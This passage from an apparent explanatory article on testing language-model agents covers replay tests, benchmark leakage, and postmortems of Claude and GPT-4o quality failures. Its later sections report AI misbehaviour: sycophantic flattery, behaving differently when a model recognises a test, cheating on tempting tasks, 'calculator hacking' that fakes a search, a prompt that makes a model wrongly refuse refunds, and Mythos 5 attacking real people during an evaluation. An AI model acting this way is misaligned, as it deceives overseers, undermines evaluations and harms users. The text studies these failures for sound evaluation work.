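| Recorded | Live test copies | Whether the tools still accept the same calls |
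| Live | Recorded | What the model does with a new prompt, until it makes a call that is not in the recording |
| Live | Live test copies | Whether the agent completes the task |

With both parts recorded, the test can be exactly repeatable, which makes it suitable for running after every change to the harness. It is little use for testing prompt changes, because the recorded responses answered the old prompt. If the replay software requires an exact match, the test fails after any edit to the prompt, even an added comma. If it returns the responses in order without checking the prompt, the test passes regardless of the prompt. Recorded tool outputs, like recorded driving images, cannot show what would have happened after a different action.

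Huo and colleagues say that current test frameworks give limited support for replay. They call for replay that is repeatable enough for regression tests, and for tool stand-ins that also reproduce how a tool's description affects the model's choices. They propose both as future work and report no results from either.

Tests can also check a recorded run. A test can require that the agent looked up an order before refunding it, without fixing the rest of the sequence, since several orders of steps may be acceptable. It can also check the final state, such as whether the database contains exactly one refund. Huo and colleagues observe that monitoring products already record agents' steps, but that developers rarely turn what they see in those records into automatic tests.

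### Changes to prompts and providers

An agent that passed its tests last month may fail them today even though nobody has edited its code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists three causes: the provider releases a new version of the model, somebody edits the prompt, or there are changes to the documents the model uses. Faults on a provider's servers can have the same effect, as they did for some Claude users in 2025.

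*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li et al., 2025) illustrates the first cause with an invented home assistant. When a user says "It's too dark to read", the assistant turns on the lights. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks whether the user would like the lamp on. Both responses are reasonable, and a test that looks for errors would accept either, but the question adds an extra exchange before users get what they want.

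A prompt can have the same role as the second component in the text-reader example. Suppose the retailer's first model offered refunds too readily, so an engineer added a line to the prompt telling it to refuse unless the customer insists. A newer model that is already careful may follow the same line and refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them. The new model could score higher on every benchmark and still do worse with this prompt.

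The retailer can reduce the risk by staying on a fixed model version, if the provider offers one, until it has tested the next. The test should run both versions on the same requests, with the real prompt and tools. Reading the requests that only the new version gets wrong can also help, since they may point to a line in the prompt that is no longer needed.

### What developers of agents test

Hasan and colleagues examined the tests in 39 open-source frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to tools and the code that coordinates the steps of a task. Less than 5% went to planning by the language model, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Developers mostly handled varying outputs with familiar, less strict checks, such as whether a response contains an expected item. Only about 1% used methods designed for language models, such as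 DeepEval, a library for scoring their outputs.

These shares probably understate how much developers check prompts. The study covered unit tests, but a team may evaluate its prompts by hand or with a separate benchmark. One test function can also run a prompt on a thousand requests, while testing a tool may take twenty small ones. But checks outside the test suite don't run automatically after each change, so they are easy to skip.

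Other surveys also find that testing is narrow. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that developers concentrated on basic functions and on restricting high-risk actions, but the restrictions did not consistently cover every way a model's output could lead to an action. Huo and colleagues cite a finding that only 7–8% of agent tests concern requirements such as security, speed and recovery from failures, and most of those tests concern security.

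Xiong and colleagues measured how thoroughly the tests of ten widely used agents exercise the harness. They traced which code depends on the model's output, directly or through other code. On average, this code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, since much of it determines what the harness does with a response.

| Average over ten agents | Code that depends on the model's output | Whole project |
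|---|---|---|
| Lines that tests run | 44% | 49% |
| Branches that tests follow | 41% | 37% |

Xiong and colleagues report that tests reach less than half of the code that handles the model's output. But by their figures, tests reach almost as much of this code as of the rest, and cover slightly more of its branches. Coverage ranges from 5% of the relevant lines in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. Existing tests did worse in mutation testing, catching only 34% of the faults that the researchers planted in this code.

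Testing components together is difficult partly because a useful test has to set up several of them in a consistent state. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator, HarnessTester, that gives a language model an explicit description of the contracts between parts of the harness, including data formats, required states and the order of calls. Its tests caught 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best of four general-purpose generators caught two. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, including 88 that were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of the report. Contracts help here because the harness is written code, so somebody can state its correct behaviour. No similar contract exists for the model's decisions, so the retailer still has to test those by running the agent.

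## Why do tested models still fail in use?

Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent resolves 90% of test requests, and the code around it passes every test. Customers may still complain a week after release that the agent has got worse. The same thing happens to companies that sell language models, even though they test far more than the retailer could. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of such failures.

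### Three faults in Claude in 2025

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the software that serves the models.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for a coming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers sent many more to the wrong place. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A user whose first message went to a wrong server was likely to have later messages go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

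On 25 August, engineers misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English could get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was a compiler bug that an older workaround had hidden. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch in precision. Claude's next-token probabilities are in BF16, but the compiler ran some operations in FP32 because the chip handles that format faster. As a result, operations that needed to use the same most probable token could use different ones.

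As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.5012. FP32 can store this number almost exactly, but the nearest BF16 number is 0.5. If one operation finds the maximum in FP32, and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, the second operation discards the most probable token, because 0.5 is less than 0.5012.

In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly by allowing mistakes among the least probable of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

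This bug was hard to reproduce because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU, so comparing outputs with the CPU results could expose the bug, but only if the tester happened to use an affected batch size. Anthropic confirmed the bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others.

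### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage

Before these incidents, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try changes by hand, and released changes to small "canary" groups first. None of these checks showed the damage that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, an agent that writes a syntax error will usually get an error message and correct the line, so it completes the task and the benchmark records a success.

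Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose requests normally succeed 90% of the time, but those sent to the wrong server succeed only 80% of the time. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.08 percentage points. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting that fall would take about 2.2 million trials per version. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 1.6 points, which would still take about 5,900 trials per version to detect. An evaluation that bypassed the faulty routing would not detect the problem however many trials it included.

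Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. The three faults had different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Engineers also could not freely read the affected conversations, because the company's privacy rules limit their access, especially to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback.

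Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and switched to an exact but slightly slower version of top-k. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could catch a routing error, and to build better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

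### Claude Code in 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026, but this time the model servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

One was a deliberate compromise. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. In internal tests, the model then gave slightly worse answers much faster on most tasks. Users said they preferred the better answers, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Tests could not show whether users would accept the loss of quality.

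Another was a bug in how Claude Code handled old conversations. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of each recent conversation, which makes the next message cheaper to handle, and delete the copy after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, since the cached copy was already gone, but a mistake made it delete reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its decisions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

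The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To catch the bug, a test would have to leave a session idle for an hour, send at least two messages, and check the history after the second, because the correct and faulty code produce the same history after the first. An engineer who thought of this case could use a simulated clock to write an exact unit test that runs in well under a second. Ordinary comparison had similarly missed the fault in the compiled model that first went wrong on its fifth call.

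Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company later had two of its models review the faulty change and the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The remaining change was to the system prompt, the instructions that Claude Code sends with every conversation. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When complaints arrived, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the word limits on 20 April.

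A broader set of evaluations finds more real problems but also raises more false alarms, as a larger set of flaky tests does. The 3% drop is more convincing than a single alarm because it appeared in two models and users were already complaining.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this prompt. It has also added gradual rollouts and soak periods for any change that might lower quality. In a soak period, a change runs for a while before the company extends it. Anthropic also said more of its staff would use the exact version customers get, instead of one with experimental features.

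### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Anthropic's evaluations mostly failed to detect a loss of quality, while some of OpenAI's tests favoured a faulty model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

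OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing a model update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

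The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so entanglement was probably part of the problem. One change rewarded the model in training for replies that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings. If flattery raises those ratings, both the training and the test favour a model that flatters, and running the test on more users will not reveal the problem.

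OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned to let interested users try models early, and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even if A/B test results were good.

### Inputs in use differ from test inputs

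A held-out test set measures accuracy only on inputs like those it contains. Suppose the retailer's classifier labels 96% of emails and 86% of chat messages correctly. If 90% of the test messages are emails, it scores 95%. If half of all messages later come through the chat window, accuracy falls to 91%, although nobody has changed the model or the code. This change in the inputs is called distribution shift. Underspecification makes its effect harder to predict, because two classifiers with the same test score may lose different amounts of accuracy.

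The right answers can also change while the messages stay the same. If the retailer assigns cancellations of shipped orders to the refunds team, some messages will belong in a different category. Comparing new messages with old ones would reveal the move to chat, but not the new rule.

Safety testers looking for rare failures in language models often choose difficult or hostile prompts on purpose, and the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast the ordinary rate by replaying real conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took conversations users had with an older model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20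 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real replies and compared the results with the forecast.

A test of the replay method used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Thirteen comparisons, drawn from several of these releases, involved behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and which an older set of difficult prompts also covered. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But assuming that nothing would change was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate than this baseline for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and was no better on average.

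The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and production software, which mattered more than changes in what users asked.

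Agents are harder to replay because a new model may call a tool in ways the old one never did. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. When the simulator had only the basic set-up, a second model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original tool results, a copy of the code and other information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

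Testing a model on old conversations cannot reveal failures that those conversations do not trigger, such as those that come with a new ability. It also tends to miss very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The best data are also private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get them. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

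### Test items in the training data

A held-out test is also unreliable if the model has trained on some of the test examples. Suppose the retailer's classifier is right about 90% of new messages, but 20% of the test messages are copies of training messages, perhaps because customers sent the same complaint twice. If the classifier has memorised those, it scores 92% on the test. The retailer can remove the duplicates because it has both sets of messages, but a developer who buys access to a language model usually cannot inspect its training data to check for them.

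SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks on which agents' scores varied between runs, is a well-documented example of this leakage. Its tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects, and hidden unit tests check whether a model's fix is correct. The bug reports and original fixes are public, so they easily get into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported evidence of leakage in every leading model the company tested. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of certain tasks or fixes from memory. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

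The same investigation found that many of the hidden tests were wrong. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for features that their task descriptions do not ask for.

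Leakage helps a model more when the tests are flawed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A model not trained on the fix would have had to guess the name.

About 82 tasks in the review were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them are impossible without leaked information, a model that has none can score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so scores had little room to rise without leaked information. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less leakage. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken.

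### Models that recognise a test

An ordinary program such as next_date returns the same answer to a tester as to a customer, so its tests do not have to look realistic. A language model may behave differently when there are signs that it is in a test, such as an invented company or a temptation that seems too convenient. If it does, the test does not measure how the model behaves in use.

Recent models often recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never showing such awareness to nearly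 matching American ones within a few months.

These rates depend on how researchers define recognition. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, checked whether the original model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and checked whether it reasoned about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it.

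| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

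The first column measures a model's ability to recognise a test. Almost anyone could tell that a contest problem is a test, and knowing this does not help a model solve it. The other columns show what the model wrote in its reasoning without being asked, which is more relevant to its behaviour. Replayed conversations look like real use on all three measures, which is a strong reason to use them.

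Anthropic tried to measure whether recognising a test influenced Mythos 5.2's decisions. In its November 2026 evaluation, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. The objection is fair, because a model that recognises a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise carry out, or it might think nobody can get hurt and carry out a request it would normally refuse.

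Experiments have found effects from both lowering and raising a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that awareness had been improving its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blogger took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and the blogger calls the results very tentative.

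*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. A correct description of the purpose and an incorrect one moved the success rate in opposite directions.

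One metamorphic test adds a line about testing to the input and requires the model's behaviour to stay the same. Passing it is weak evidence that the model will behave the same way in real use. If the model already treats the input as a test, the extra line adds no information, so its behaviour may stay the same even if it would behave differently with real customers. A model that often recognises tests gives a reason to trust its good results less, but this does not show that it is hiding bad behaviour. Even if the model rarely recognises tests, the results may not carry over to real use, because the test inputs may be unrepresentative.

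Models also mistake real situations for tests. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

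### Gradual rollout and monitoring

Only real use tests a model on exactly the inputs it has to handle, so many teams treat a release as a further stage of testing. In a gradual rollout, a new version first handles a small share of requests, and the team increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that for the most capable models, testing before release is still necessary, but control should depend mainly on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling.

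Suppose a new version of the retailer's agent promises a forbidden refund in 1% of its replies. If it handles 5% of the 2,000 daily messages, it writes 100 replies a day, and the chance of at least one bad promise within three days is 95%. About three customers will have received one in that time, compared with 60 if the new version had handled every message. This benefit depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem. If staff investigate only after the third complaint, roughly the same number of customers receive a bad promise either way, but it takes longer with the small rollout.

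A gradual rollout can also miss faults that appear only later. The misrouting of Claude requests affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 traffic for over three weeks, until an unrelated change made it much worse. The bug in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a short trial might include few of those. A rollout doesn't help either if the team watches the wrong measure, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

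Continuous evaluation sends test requests with known answers through the live system, on the same path as customers' requests, so it can catch wrong settings and misrouting that a test on a separate server would miss. But the scores are noisy. If the retailer sends 200 labelled messages an hour through a classifier with 95% accuracy, the hourly score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a single result can reveal only a large drop. If each hourly test has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, there will be one about every four days. Pooling a day's results helps only if the messages differ from hour to hour, because a fixed classifier mostly gives the same answers to repeated messages.

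User reports cover problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic says they helped identify the faults in both of its cases, especially when users posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. But users can only report faults they encounter, and they report some kinds more than others. A customer will probably complain about being wrongly refused a refund, but probably not about being wrongly granted one. People may also enjoy a flattering answer without realising that it is bad advice.

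Diagnosing a fault usually requires reading the conversation, which may contain an address, a medical problem or a company's private code. The retailer could ask customers for permission to read a conversation when they report a problem, as the feedback buttons in Claude and ChatGPT in effect do. It would then have detailed evidence about the complaints but much less about conversations where nobody noticed a problem. Even if it cannot reproduce a fault, it can return to the previous version while it investigates, provided it has kept the old weights, prompt and settings together.
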